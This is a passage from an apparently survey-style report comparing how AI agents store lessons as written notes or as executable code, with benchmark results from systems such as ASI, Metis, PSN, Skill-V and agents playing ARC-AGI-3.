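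Tests that a model writes for itself can be almost as weak. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, note that passing SkillWeaver's generated tests may show only that a function doesn't fail as soon as it runs. This is slightly harsh, since SkillWeaver's judge also gives feedback at the testing stage. But the judge has no correct answer to check results against, and a model that misunderstood the function's purpose will probably choose test inputs that fit the misunderstanding.

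Agreement between solutions is a more reliable sign of correctness when the model is better. On geometry problems, the answer that most of CodeLlama's solutions agreed on was right only 8% of the time, so TroVE could easily have saved functions from wrong solutions. The check is much more reliable with GPT-4 on algebra problems, where the agreed answer was right 72% of the time.

Testing against known answers gives better evidence, even when there are only a few. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, each function had to handle just three solved examples. With five of the six functions, GPT-3.5 then solved more than 90% of new problems, helped by the fact that all problems of one type had the same form. The tests were useful for rejecting bad functions but rarely led to better ones. After a failed test, the model could rewrite only the call, not the function, and error messages helped it correct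 a mistake in just 2 of 60 trials. The bigger difficulty is that an agent at work seldom has solved examples. A firm that sends an agent to fetch November's invoice, for example, doesn't already have a correct copy to check it against.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* also describes two more demanding checks. SemiA translates a skill's instructions and code into logical rules to test whether the skill could violate stated safety requirements. AgentClick has engineers approve or edit each procedure before the agent uses it in real work. Human reviewers make mistakes, though how many depends on the code. In an experiment with TroVE, six people judged whether solutions to 100 questions were correct. They were right 77% of the time and took 25.5 seconds per question when the solutions used only basic functions, compared with 87% and 17.5 seconds when the solutions used TroVE's functions.

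An agent can also keep checking programs after adding them to its library. Li describes PSN, a system that reorganizes its stored programs and undoes the change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. This can catch faults that no test covered, but only after the agent has run the faulty code on real tasks.

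## Notes and programs compared on the same experience

A skill library can raise an agent's score, but the agent might have done just as well with the same lessons in words. To test this, researchers give an agent the same kind of experience and have it save notes in one run and programs in another. So far, programs have beaten notes in one study, fallen slightly behind them in another, and made the agent do worse than it did with no memory in a third. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how strictly the agent tests a program before saving it and in how large a job each program covers.

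### Testing a program by replaying an old task

Wang and colleagues built a web agent called Agent Skill Induction (ASI). Their notation puts notes into M and programs into A. ASI works through the tasks on a website in order, never sees the right answers, and learns only from runs that a language model approves.

One task was to count the customer reviews of an online shop that contained the word "satisfied". The agent clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", typed the word into a search box, clicked "Search" and told the user "2". ASI cleans up such a record by deleting steps that caused errors and shortening the model's reasoning to one sentence per step. The model then wrote two functions from this record. `open_marketing_reviews` opens the reviews page, and `search_reviews` searches that page for any term.

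Giving the agent the same task again would be a poor test, because it might ignore the new functions and click through the pages as before. So the model rewrites the old run to use them:

| Original run | Rewritten run |
|---|---|
| Click "Marketing", click "All Reviews" | `open_marketing_reviews()` |
| Type "satisfied", click "Search" | `search_reviews("satisfied")` |
| Tell the user "2" | (deleted) |

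The last step already contains the answer, so replaying it would end the run with "2" even if both functions did nothing. The harness therefore deletes all primitive actions after the last function call, runs the calls, and lets the agent finish the task by itself, which here means reading the number off the page again.

The new run must then pass three checks. The judge must find that the run solved the task, the run must call at least one new function, and every such call must change something on the page. ASI adds only the functions that the run called.

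This is still one model's judgment of one run, so it can miss a lot, but in practice it is a fairly strict filter. On the shopping site, ASI saved something about half as often as the notes system in Wang and colleagues' comparison (15.6% of the time versus 31.4%).

### Programs ahead on WebArena

The notes system, Agent Workflow Memory, stores procedures from successful runs as text. Wang and colleagues ran it on the same 812 WebArena tasks as ASI, using the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and cleaning the records in the same way.

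| | No memory | Text procedures | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Steps per task | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract advertises gains of 23.5% over no memory and 11.3% over text. Both are relative figures:

(40.4 − 32.7) / 32.7 = 23.5%

(40.4 − 36.3) / 36.3 = 11.3%

The gains are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The 4.1-point lead over text amounts to about 33 tasks. It is at least consistent, since programs beat text by 2.0 to 5.3 points on all five websites and on the tasks that span several sites.

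The saving in steps comes partly from how steps are counted, because a function call counts as one step no matter how many clicks it makes. But the model does make fewer decisions, and each decision takes time and costs money.

### How much of the gain came from testing

ASI differs from the text system in two ways. It tests what it learns, and it can call what it has learned. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these with further versions of the agent on the shopping site:

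| What the agent saved | Where it went | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Memory | 32.6% |
| Tested program | Memory | 36.4% |
| Tested program, put back into words | Memory | 39.0% |
| Tested program | Action set | 40.1% |

Between the top and bottom rows there are 7.5 points. An agent that could only read its tested skills, as ordinary text, gained 6.4 of them. Being able to call the skills added the remaining 1.1 points, which on a site with 187 tasks is two tasks. Testing therefore explains far more of the gain than callability does. (The second row is lower than the third because the model kept trying to call programs that weren't in its action set.)

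The table's 32.6% for untested text looks odd because it exactly matches the agent's score on this site with no memory in the main experiment, where the text system scored 34.8%. If 34.8% is the right starting point, tested text accounts for 4.2 of the 5.3 points, so the conclusion doesn't change.

The tested text had been a program before the model put it back into words, so part of the 6.4 points may come from the discipline of writing a function. To write one, a model has to decide where one job ends and the next begins, and which details should be inputs. The notes that the text system wrote for this site were messier. One mixed searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, and another was labeled as a way to find gaming accessories, although its steps would have worked for almost any product. Wang and colleagues did not test notes that had been notes from the start, so it's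 hard to say how much this discipline mattered. Either way, code helped the agent mainly while it was learning, and afterwards the agent could do nearly as well with a description in words.

### Long tasks and live websites

Callable programs had a clearer advantage on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote tasks that combine several jobs and scored each task by the share of checkpoints the agent reached. Averaged over the five sites, the agent scored 41% in 24.5 steps with no memory, 59% in 20.6 steps with text, and 80% in 15.0 steps with programs.

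In one of these tasks, a customer has moved house and needs new billing and shipping addresses. With no memory, the agent wandered around the shop until it reached the 50-step limit. With text procedures, it finished in 27 steps. With programs, it finished in 4, calling one function to open the address settings and another to fill in the details. Each call replaced three to six of the steps the agent had needed with text.

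The case shows what a function can save, but it is extreme, since the average saving over text was about a quarter. Wang and colleagues also chose long, repetitive tasks because they expected programs to do well on them. They did not try tested text here, so testing could again account for much of the 21-point lead over untested text.

They then moved the agent from WebArena's copies of websites to live ones, with ten look-up tasks for each:

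| | No memory | Text procedures | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (shopping) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit (forum) | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps (travel) | 63.3% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

On Target, a function for finding products still worked, but one for sorting them failed because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target uses a sidebar. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and didn't use the sorting function. The agent again took fewer steps with programs on all three sites, for example 3.4 against 5.0 on Target. But each site had ten tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by ten percentage points, which is more than the gap between text and programs on Google Maps.

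### Programs behind on AppWorld

The profiling study in *Metis* was designed to vary only the form of storage, and code performed much worse than notes. GPT-4o worked through AppWorld's 90 training tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each task and saved either notes or functions.

Writing the functions took Sonnet 562 rounds, about 2.5 times the 224 it needed for the notes. It could usually write a note after reading the record once, but for a function it had to look up how the apps worked, run the code and fix what broke. Each of those rounds was short, so the difference in tokens was smaller (4.3 million for the functions and 3.3 million for the notes).

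Once written, the functions were cheaper to use. On the tasks that GPT-4o solved under all three conditions, the totals were:

| | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.4 million | 375 |
| Notes | 1.5 million | 272 |
| Code | 1.1 million | 204 |

Code took 1.0 million more tokens to build than notes but saved 0.4 million in use. At that rate, the agent would have to go through these tasks about two and a half times before code used fewer tokens overall. This estimate is rough because it ignores tasks that some versions failed, and because the tokens for building and for using the store came from two models with different prices.

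The functions often didn't work, though, and all of that assumes they do. The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. In one, the agent repeated all 90 tasks with a store built from those same tasks. In the other, it did each task with a store built only from earlier tasks, as it would in real use.

| | Notes | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Store built from all the tasks | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| Store built from earlier tasks only | 73.3% | 53.3% |
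| Loss | 5.6 points | 22.3 points |

The agent scored 63.3% with no memory. In the realistic setting, it solved nine more tasks with notes than it did without memory, and nine fewer with code.

*Metis* attributes the damage to two causes. Sonnet tended to write functions that fitted the one run it had just read, including any mistakes in it. GPT-4o then called these functions without seeing their code, and was less careful when it had a function to rely on. If a function returned an empty or wrong result, the agent often accepted it, whereas an agent with only notes would check the app again.

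The 22.3-point loss is probably a little too large, because the researchers removed one broken function by hand before testing the full code library but made no such correction to the notes. This affects only the 75.6% score, not the comparison between 53.3% with code and 63.3% with nothing.

### The same idea with better-written code

The complete Metis system keeps notes and turns a plan into code only after the agent has selected it repeatedly. To see what each half contributes, its developers also built a version with notes alone and one with code alone. Both learned from the training tasks and then faced a separate, smaller set:

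| | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.1% | 74,400 | 11.46 |
| Notes only | 62.3% | 55,600 | 9.25 |
| Code only | 60.2% | 58,700 | 8.89 |

This time code helped nearly as much as notes did. The tasks were different and the store no longer changed during the test, so the two experiments aren't exactly comparable. Still, the researchers had changed how the agent writes code in ways that address the earlier failures. The model that writes the functions now receives the wording of the tasks but not the record of the agent's actions, so it can't copy the agent's mistakes. The harness also rejects any function that doesn't compile or relies on code the library lacks.

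Neither measure checks that a function gives the right answer, so together they are still a weaker test than ASI's. But they were apparently enough to make a harmful library useful.

Code lost its efficiency advantage in this experiment. The agent took slightly fewer steps with code than with notes but used slightly more tokens. Building each store took about 4.9 million tokens, although code took 6.08 rounds per task and notes took 2.84.

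### Eleven models and no test of correctness

Wang and colleagues and the *Metis* researchers each tested their own system, mostly on a single benchmark. The models that did the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are far behind current ones. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, with eleven models on three benchmarks covering AppWorld, office documents and data science.

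Their agent saved one item after each task, either a note or a Python function. In a second setup, it divided each task into subtasks and saved one item for each of those. The full text of a function went into the context along with its name, so unlike GPT-4o in the Metis study, the model could read the code before calling it. The average scores were:

| | No memory | Notes | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
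| One item per task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One item per subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Notes did better than functions in both comparisons, by 2.9 and 1.4 points. How much of a task an item covered mattered at least as much as its form. Functions for whole tasks lowered the score by 4.1 points, while functions for subtasks raised it by 0.5.

About half of the 2.9-point gap comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. On AppWorld it scored 27.3% with no memory, 17.0% with notes and 1.0% with functions. In 69% of the tasks it stopped within two steps because it called the retrieved function and treated the task as finished, even though a function written for one shopping order won't complete a different one. It almost never did this with the smaller functions.

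Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, scored 77.5% on AppWorld with functions for subtasks, compared with 72.4% with notes and 68.3% with neither. However, Feng and colleagues found no clear relationship across the eleven models between how capable a model is and whether it does better with notes or code.

They do offer an explanation for why notes carried over better. They rate each stored item by comparing its description with the descriptions of all the tasks:

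utility = specificity × abstractness

An item scores high on specificity if it closely matches at least one task, and high on abstractness if it is about equally relevant to many tasks. A note on ordering one particular weight bench would be specific but not abstract, while advice to read instructions carefully would be abstract but not specific. Notes had higher utility than functions on every benchmark, and agents did better on tasks for which they had retrieved items of higher utility. When Feng and colleagues split a library in half by utility, the higher-scoring half gave better results in all six comparisons.

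The score is not based on what a function does, so it can't detect bugs. There were probably many, since between 75% and 83% of the items the agent saved came from tasks it had not solved. The agent removed functions that would not load, but it did not check that the rest worked.

This makes the result easier to reconcile with ASI's. Notes did better when neither form had passed a test. In ASI's ablation, where the text and the programs had passed the same test, their results differed by two tasks. A bad function does more harm than a bad note, so a lack of testing hurts code more.

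### Facts and procedures in a traffic simulator

Not every lesson can take both forms. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent practice with SUMO, a road traffic simulator. The agent used Claude Opus 5 and saved 150 skills and 153 pages of knowledge over about 80 hours. Each skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts that the agent can run. Each page contains facts, such as how drivers settle into routes that none of them can improve on.

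Other models then used this store for 40 new tasks, such as building a four-way intersection with traffic lights. A separate session of Claude Opus 5 reran the simulations and judged the results.

| Tasks solved, out of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 16 |
| Pages only | 35 | 19 |
| Skills only | 37 | 20 |
| Both | 38 | 23 |

Skills helped a little more than pages. For both models, the gains from each store alone add up exactly to the gain from using both (1 + 3 = 4 for one model and 3 + 4 = 7 for the other). This suggests the two stores helped with different difficulties, although with 40 tasks the exact match could be luck. With DeepSeek, the median task cost $0.78 with both stores and at least $1.31 with only one, but Qwen cost the most with both.

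This doesn't show that code beats notes, because the skills are largely notes themselves and contain different information from the pages. What the agent chose to save is more useful evidence, because it shows that a failed attempt can produce a true and useful note even without a program worth keeping. In one practice task, the agent tried to simulate a bike-sharing scheme and concluded three times that SUMO lacked something it needed. Each time, a second model acting as critic found that SUMO could do it. The agent ran out of attempts without a working procedure to save as a skill, so it wrote a page explaining what SUMO can do for shared bikes and what needs extra code.

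The agent could also open and repair its scripts. While working on a task with GPS data, it reused an old script for downloading maps, but the script failed on areas with negative longitudes, such as New York. The agent fixed the fault and saved the corrected version.

### Code that robots' agents can read and change

Two recent studies of robots give their agents the same freedom, and both use current models. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent controls a robot arm by writing programs, and each skill it saves contains written advice as well as code. Xie and colleagues compared agents with and without these skills on ten simulated tasks, such as moving a packet of cream cheese to a basket. The skills reduced the average time for all four models tested (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5), by between 8% for Astra and 72% for Opus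 5. All four also succeeded more often on the first try. These results show that saved skills still help current models, but not how much of the gain was due to the code, since the advice and the code were tested together.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how models use existing code. They gave each model the same library of robot skills and asked it to write a program for jobs such as packing syringes and plugging in a USB-C cable. The model could call the skills, copy and alter them, or write new code. It then had two rounds of feedback to improve its program.

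| | New code in the first program | Success at first | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest effort) | 24% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra | 4–7% | 38–45% | 44–48% |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both started at 45%, but Sonnet gained only one point from the feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude that ready-made skills limit what weaker models can do but give stronger ones something to build on. The pattern is clear, but seven models are too few to establish the cause, since a model that repairs programs well may also be more inclined to write new code. "Weaker" is also an odd label for GPT-6 Astra, which solved every task in Xie and colleagues' simulation without any saved skills.

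Models tend to patch inherited code even when they can rewrite it. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents developed their programs using exact object positions from the simulator, then had to adapt them to camera images. The programs barely grew after the switch, from 12.0 skills to 12.7 on average, while agents that had worked from images throughout ended up with 16.1.

Whether the inherited program helped depended on the task. On a threading task, agents that began with exact positions succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 2% for agents that used images from the start. On a tool-hanging task, the agents that began with exact positions succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The inherited program helped when its approach tolerated small errors in position and hurt when it needed exact positions, but agents mostly kept the approach even when it hurt.

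## What happens to stored notes and code when the task changes

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) tracks what happened to the files in an agent's memory, which success rates don't show. The agent wrote programs and notes while playing a series of puzzle games, and decided for itself what to keep when the puzzle changed. It stopped using most of its programs but never removed a claim from its notes.

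### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that test how efficiently a player learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has up to seven actions, labeled ACTION1 to ACTION7, plus a reset. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win. The only feedback is a score, which rises each time the player clears a level and moves to the next. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

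Within a game, the action names stay the same from level to level, but the layout, the objects and the winning condition change. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that it designed later levels to combine ideas from earlier ones. A player therefore has to remember the game's rules and forget the details of the last level, without being told which is which. An early version of Wu and colleagues' agent cleared level 1 of one game on the theory that it was pushing boxes, then failed level 2 by relying on the same theory, so they count each level as a new task.

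### A complete log to fall back on

The agent's design comes from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The harness appends every action and resulting board, without summarizing them, to one text file that can grow to 320,000 lines. When the agent needs something from the past, it searches the file with code.

The benchmark scores each level by dividing a good human player's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Much of the benefit depended on running code on the log. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search for text, and 38.3% when it could also run Python.

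Wu and colleagues gave their agent only the location of the log. The model had to write and run a script to find out what the board looked like. It then submitted a list of moves, which the harness played. Only the files carried over to the model's next turn. The agent could run as many scripts on the log as it liked without affecting its score, but every experimental move in the game lowered it.

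The study covered seven runs. One used Claude Opus 4.7 and cleared 116 levels, three used Claude Opus 5 and cleared 179 to 183 each, and three used a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and cleared 34 to 42 each. Together, the agents wrote 4,907 scripts and moved from one level to the next 689 times.

### What became of the scripts

Once the agent has moved on to a new level, a script from an earlier one can meet four fates:

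| Outcome | What the agent does after the change of level |
|---|---|
| Reused by reference | Writes a new script that loads or runs the old one |
| Reused by copying | Writes a new script containing an exact copy of one of its functions |
| Rewritten | Writes a new version to replace it |
| Abandoned | None of these |

The agents wrote 2,319 scripts in levels that they later cleared and left. They abandoned 1,726 of these scripts (74%), rewrote 523 (23%), and reused 70 (3%) without rewriting them.

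Scripts often ran other scripts, but mostly ones from the same level. Only 33 of 630 such references were to a script from an earlier level. Functions were copied across levels a little more often, in 72 of the 562 cases where the same function appeared in two scripts. All of the reuse across levels came from the three Opus 5 runs.

Most scripts couldn't have kept working after the task changed because they contained details specific to one level. Of the 273 scripts that other scripts referred to, 229 had five or more hard-coded numbers in the code that runs when the script loads. In the game sp80, a script for level 5 begins by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns. Level 6 has a different board, so the script is already wrong before the agent calls any of its functions.

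Rewriting let the agent separate the rules from the details. In the game su15, the agent adapted its level 5 simulator for level 6 by keeping five functions that contained the game's rules and replacing four that described things such as the pieces on the board and the winning condition. In six of the seven runs, a new version dropped more than half of the old version's functions.

Within a level, these agents ran their code as skills and also read and retyped it as notes. From one level to the next, they used it almost entirely as notes.

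### Notes that only grow

The agents' written notes only got longer. Each Opus 5 run produced about 1.3 megabytes of notes, mostly sorted under level headings. When the agent found a mistake, it left the false claim in place and added a correction below it.

In the game wa30, the agent first wrote in its notes that the player was two cells wide. It later called this wrong in a section headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" and gave the width as one cell. Eighty actions later, it restored the two-cell width in a "MAJOR REVISION". The first claim was right, but both it and the mistaken correction stayed in the file, 65 lines apart, and the agent marked neither as withdrawn.

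This did little harm because the agent could settle any contradiction by checking the log. An agent without a log would have to guess which entry to believe. Outdated notes don't have to pile up like this. Metis marks them as invalid, and *PACMI* (2026) also records which notes depend on which others. When new evidence replaces one note, the system re-evaluates those that depend on it.

Wu and colleagues' earlier agent, which kept its whole memory as prose, came to treat a guess as fact. It repeatedly summarized its history, reducing 2,416 entries to 106. From a bar on the screen, it inferred that the player had a limited number of moves. It filed this unconfirmed guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and relied on it from then on. If the agent had written the rule as a program, it could have checked the rule's predictions by replaying the recorded game.

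### A value that was right one level earlier

Replaying recorded evidence can't expose a belief that was true when the agent recorded it but no longer is. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks whose sideways movements mirror each other. The action that moves the blocks together in level 4 moves them apart in level 5 and together again in level 6.

All three Opus 5 agents carried the level 4 direction into level 5 and got it wrong. One of them then changed the stored value. In level 6 the new value was wrong too, so the agent failed again and changed it back. The other two made the direction an input to the function. The difference, in simplified form, is:

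```
direction = 1               # stays the same until someone edits it

def solve(direction, ...):  # needs a value every time it runs
```

In level 6, the two agents with the input tried both directions and settled on the right one within a few actions. The input prompted this search but didn't include the answer.

None of the notes contained that lesson. All three agents recorded the direction as a fact under each level heading and noted the reversal in level 5 as a correction. Wu and colleagues conclude that scripts allow this kind of repair and notes don't. That conclusion is too strong, since "test the direction at the start of each level" would be a good note. The advantage of code is that a function stops with an error when an input is missing, while a model can ignore a reminder in its notes.

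Code can also become less general when an agent rewrites it for a new task. In one Qwen run, a function for level 2 of the game tu93 took the step size as an input. When the agent rewrote the function for level 3, it replaced that input with a table of fixed steps.

Stale values like this may also help explain why the agent in the *Metis* study did so much worse with code built only from earlier tasks. In m0r0, however, the agent that kept editing the value lost at most 1.25 points. It averaged 99.95% over the 25 games, and no game can score above 100%, so it lost 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 points across all of them.

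### How far the result carries over

In designs such as Voyager's, a collection of working programs is supposed to keep growing and stay useful, but Wu and colleagues' agents accumulated old versions instead. This is good evidence that an agent that can save code won't always build a library, but there are several reasons not to apply the 74% figure elsewhere.

Minecraft's recipes are the same in every task, so a correct program for making planks stays correct. Levels of ARC-AGI-3 differ much more from one another. Most office work probably falls in between. For example, a supplier's website may stay the same for a year and then change overnight.

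With the log, the agent also lost little by discarding scripts, because it could work out their contents again. Fox and colleagues tested this by deleting all of the agent's own files after every turn. GPT-5.5's score fell from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. An agent that can't keep a full log has more reason to preserve its scripts.

The seven runs differed in model, prompt and the number of actions allowed per turn, and Wu and colleagues don't attribute differences in their results to any single cause. The share of scripts abandoned ranged from 60% to 100%, and the run at 100% had only 17 scripts that could have been carried over.

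Little other evidence is available for comparison. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, found no robot study that changed the camera, the robot or its basic commands in a controlled way and then reported how much of a stored code library still worked. In software, *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests whether agents can update written skills after a new release of the program those skills describe. Such skills can go out of date without producing an error message. The best of six agents scored 69.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed and needless updates, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*.

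### Repairing a network of programs

An agent can also update its stored skills instead of abandoning them. However, *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how repeated edits can make a general rule fit the latest case too closely, fill it with incidental details, or overwrite useful content. Systems that revise skills therefore need a way to reject bad revisions.

PSN, whose rollback rule was described earlier, applies this to Minecraft (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026, *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*). It records which programs call which others. When a task fails, a language model looks for the fault in the program that failed, then works down through the programs it called. It then edits them from the bottom up. In one case, a program for gathering iron and fuel called another to get the fuel and assumed that it had succeeded. PSN changed the first program to check the fuel after the call, and the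 second to report an error if it didn't get enough.

To avoid spoiling programs that work, PSN edits reliable ones less often. It gives each program a value V, which is its success rate minus an allowance for uncertainty. The chance that it edits a program involved in a failure is

P(edit) = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A new program has V = 0 and a 96% chance of being edited. As V approaches 1, that chance falls to 21%.

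After a success, PSN looks for programs to merge. For example, it can replace the contents of `mineOakLogs` and `mineBirchLogs` with calls to a general `mineLogs(type, num)`. This turns a fixed value into an input, much as the agents did in m0r0. PSN checks only three recent tasks when deciding whether to roll back a reorganization, so a single extra failure is enough to undo one.

Shi and colleagues compared PSN with Voyager on making a diamond tool, using the same models for both:

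| Model | PSN | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6 of 6 runs, 35 rounds on average | 2 of 6 runs, 99 rounds |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6 of 6 runs, 49 rounds | 1 of 6 runs, 94 rounds |

PSN also kept its ability to do earlier tasks as it learned new ones, while Voyager's declined. But PSN used about 107,000 tokens per task, compared with 30,000 for Voyager.

The repairs seem to matter more than the rollbacks. Without the repair step, PSN never made a diamond tool in three runs. A drop in performance triggered only one rollback in 131 rounds with GPT-5-mini and six in 180 with Qwen. One reason is that simpler checks rejected 43 of 139 proposed reorganizations before PSN changed any code.

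*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a different safeguard. The agent keeps one body of code that represents the objects in its world and separate files of procedures, which must use the object code. The harness saves a change to the object code only after every procedure has run against the new version. Like other checks that only run the code, this one can miss wrong results. With GPT-4.1-mini, this agent scored highest of the eight agents compared on two benchmarks, by 1.2 and 2.6 percentage points. On ALFWorld, it completed 41.7% of tasks, well behind the 60.1% completed by ExpeL, which stores lessons as text.

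### Written skills with a testable claim

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-V*, bring some of this testing to written skills. Each skill in their system has a procedure in words, conditions for when it applies, and a list of things that should be visible in a run that follows it. The harness checks the list automatically, using text patterns and counts, and never runs code written by a model. Each criterion has a weight, and for all the skills that apply to a task,

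score = weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria

A run passes if it scores at least 0.7 and breaks no criterion marked as essential. Skill-V then compares this verdict with the task's outcome. The criteria may be too loose if a run passes but the task fails, or too strict if a run fails the check but completes the task. In either case, a language model can propose a revision. Failed tasks can also lead to new skills.

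One skill was an instruction to keep count of the objects the agent had to collect. In a task that needed two objects, the agent collected only one and failed, but the run still passed the skill's check. The revised check counts distinct objects. Another skill was a warning against repeating steps, and its check treated any two identical actions in a row as a loop. After a successful run broke this rule, Skill-V raised the limit to three. The new check was better but still rejected two thirds of the successful runs used to test it.

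Skill-V compares each revision with the old version on stored past runs. It accepts the revision only if the revision gets no more outcomes wrong, rejects no larger a share of successes, and has no lower accuracy averaged over successes and failures.

The agent completed 95.3% of tasks on ALFWorld and 85.9% on WebShop, a simulated online store. Its library had about 200 entries. Skill1, a competing system, scored 97.5% on ALFWorld and 82.9% on WebShop, and its ALFWorld library held 5,000. On ALFWorld, Ma and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed:

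| What happens to the library | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It stays as it was at the start | 73.4% |
| The agent only adds skills | 68.8% |
| It adds skills and revises them after failed runs | 67.2% |
| It adds skills and revises them after failed and successful runs | 95.3% |
| The same, without the test on past runs | 75.0% |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of maintenance, because Skill-V also trains the model's weights while the library changes. A fairer test used the trained model with its weights fixed. It completed 78.6% of tasks with no skills, 89.0% with the original library and 95.3% with the maintained one, so maintenance added about six percentage points.

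Skill-V can narrow a bad skill's scope but can't delete the skill. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that its reliance on past runs is also a weakness when the world changes. In m0r0, for example, the recorded moves from level 4 would have supported the old direction when it no longer applied.

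## Stores that mix text and code

Researchers who compare notes with programs have to keep the two separate, but people who build agents for everyday work seldom do. They often put the instructions and code for a job in one folder. Some agents start with a note and later turn it into a program, and a few systems store facts about a person as code.

### A folder with instructions and optional scripts

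The common format for such folders is Agent Skills, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made an open standard that December. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that nine support skills and that they are converging on this format.

"Skill" here means the whole folder, which may contain no code at all, so the word is broader than "executable skill". According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the only file a skill must have is `SKILL.md`. It opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, and the instructions follow in ordinary text. A skill for the invoice agent might look like this:

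```
supplier-invoices/
    SKILL.md               name, description, instructions
    scripts/download.py    the clicks, as a program
    references/site.md     how the supplier's website is laid out
```

An agent loads it in three stages:

1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. This takes about 100 tokens per skill.
2. If a description fits the task, the model opens that skill's `SKILL.md` and reads all of it. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens.
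3. The model opens or runs the other files only when the task calls for them.

With 50 skills installed, the first stage takes about 5,000 tokens. Loading all the instructions at once could take up to 250,000.

At the third stage, `download.py` can serve as an executable skill or as a note, depending on whether the model runs it or reads it. An agent can run a script with the same general command it uses for any other program, so the harness doesn't need a new action. In Wang and colleagues' notation, installing the folder then changes M but not A, even though the agent can now do the whole download in one step. A legal rule that treated stored code and stored notes differently would have to divide folders like this one.

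The format's validation tool checks only the header of `SKILL.md`, for example whether the name contains capital letters. A skill can pass even if its instructions are wrong and its script crashes.

### Few public skills contain scripts

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces and found scripts in 3,574 of them, or 11.5%. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) sorted 11,497 software engineering skills by their main form. Only 13.6% were scripts, code libraries or applications, while 63.8% were only instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that 59.9% of 767,430 skills consisted of a single `SKILL.md` file, so at most 40.1% could include a separate script.

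Scripts are more common in at least one curated library. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a collection for research work in which 105 of 163 skills have a scripts folder. Contributors must supply tests for any skill with scripts, which the format doesn't require.

Skills without scripts often still contain code. Cao and colleagues found that 79.3% of the `SKILL.md` files they studied included commands. These commands count as notes, like other code pasted into the context.

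### Promoting a plan to a program

In the Agent Skills format, whoever writes the skill decides whether to include a script. Metis instead stores every lesson as text at first, and turns a plan into code once the agent has selected it for enough tasks. Facts and pitfalls always stay as text because they contain no steps to run.

Suppose the invoice agent has a written plan for downloading an invoice. Each time the agent selects this plan, the harness adds the current task to a list attached to the plan. When the list reaches a set length, a language model called the codifier writes one or more functions. The codifier receives the plan, the wording of the listed tasks and some earlier related ones, and the names and descriptions of the functions already in the library. It can also try things out in a practice copy of the apps.

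A task counts toward promotion even if the agent failed at it, because the codifier receives only what the user asked for, not what the agent did. For example, a failed attempt to fetch March's invoice still shows that users ask for invoices from different months.

The codifier has instructions to write small functions that can work together, and to make anything that varies between requests an input. Each function must be useful for at least two requests with different structures. This should keep the codifier from writing functions that can only fetch October's invoice, the kind of code that did a lot of damage in the *Metis* profiling study.

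Before storing a function, the harness checks that it compiles together with everything it depends on. A function that downloads a year of invoices might call `download_invoice`, which might call a function for logging in. The harness follows these calls until it finds no more, loads all the functions it found, and tries to compile the new function with them. If that fails, the codifier receives the error message and gets one more attempt. After a second failure, the harness discards the function.

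The plan remains after promotion and keeps a link to its functions, so the agent gets both when it selects the plan. The reflector can also revise the plan's text to mention the new functions. The agent can therefore read when to use a function and, if the function fails, may still have the written steps to follow.

### When promotion pays for itself

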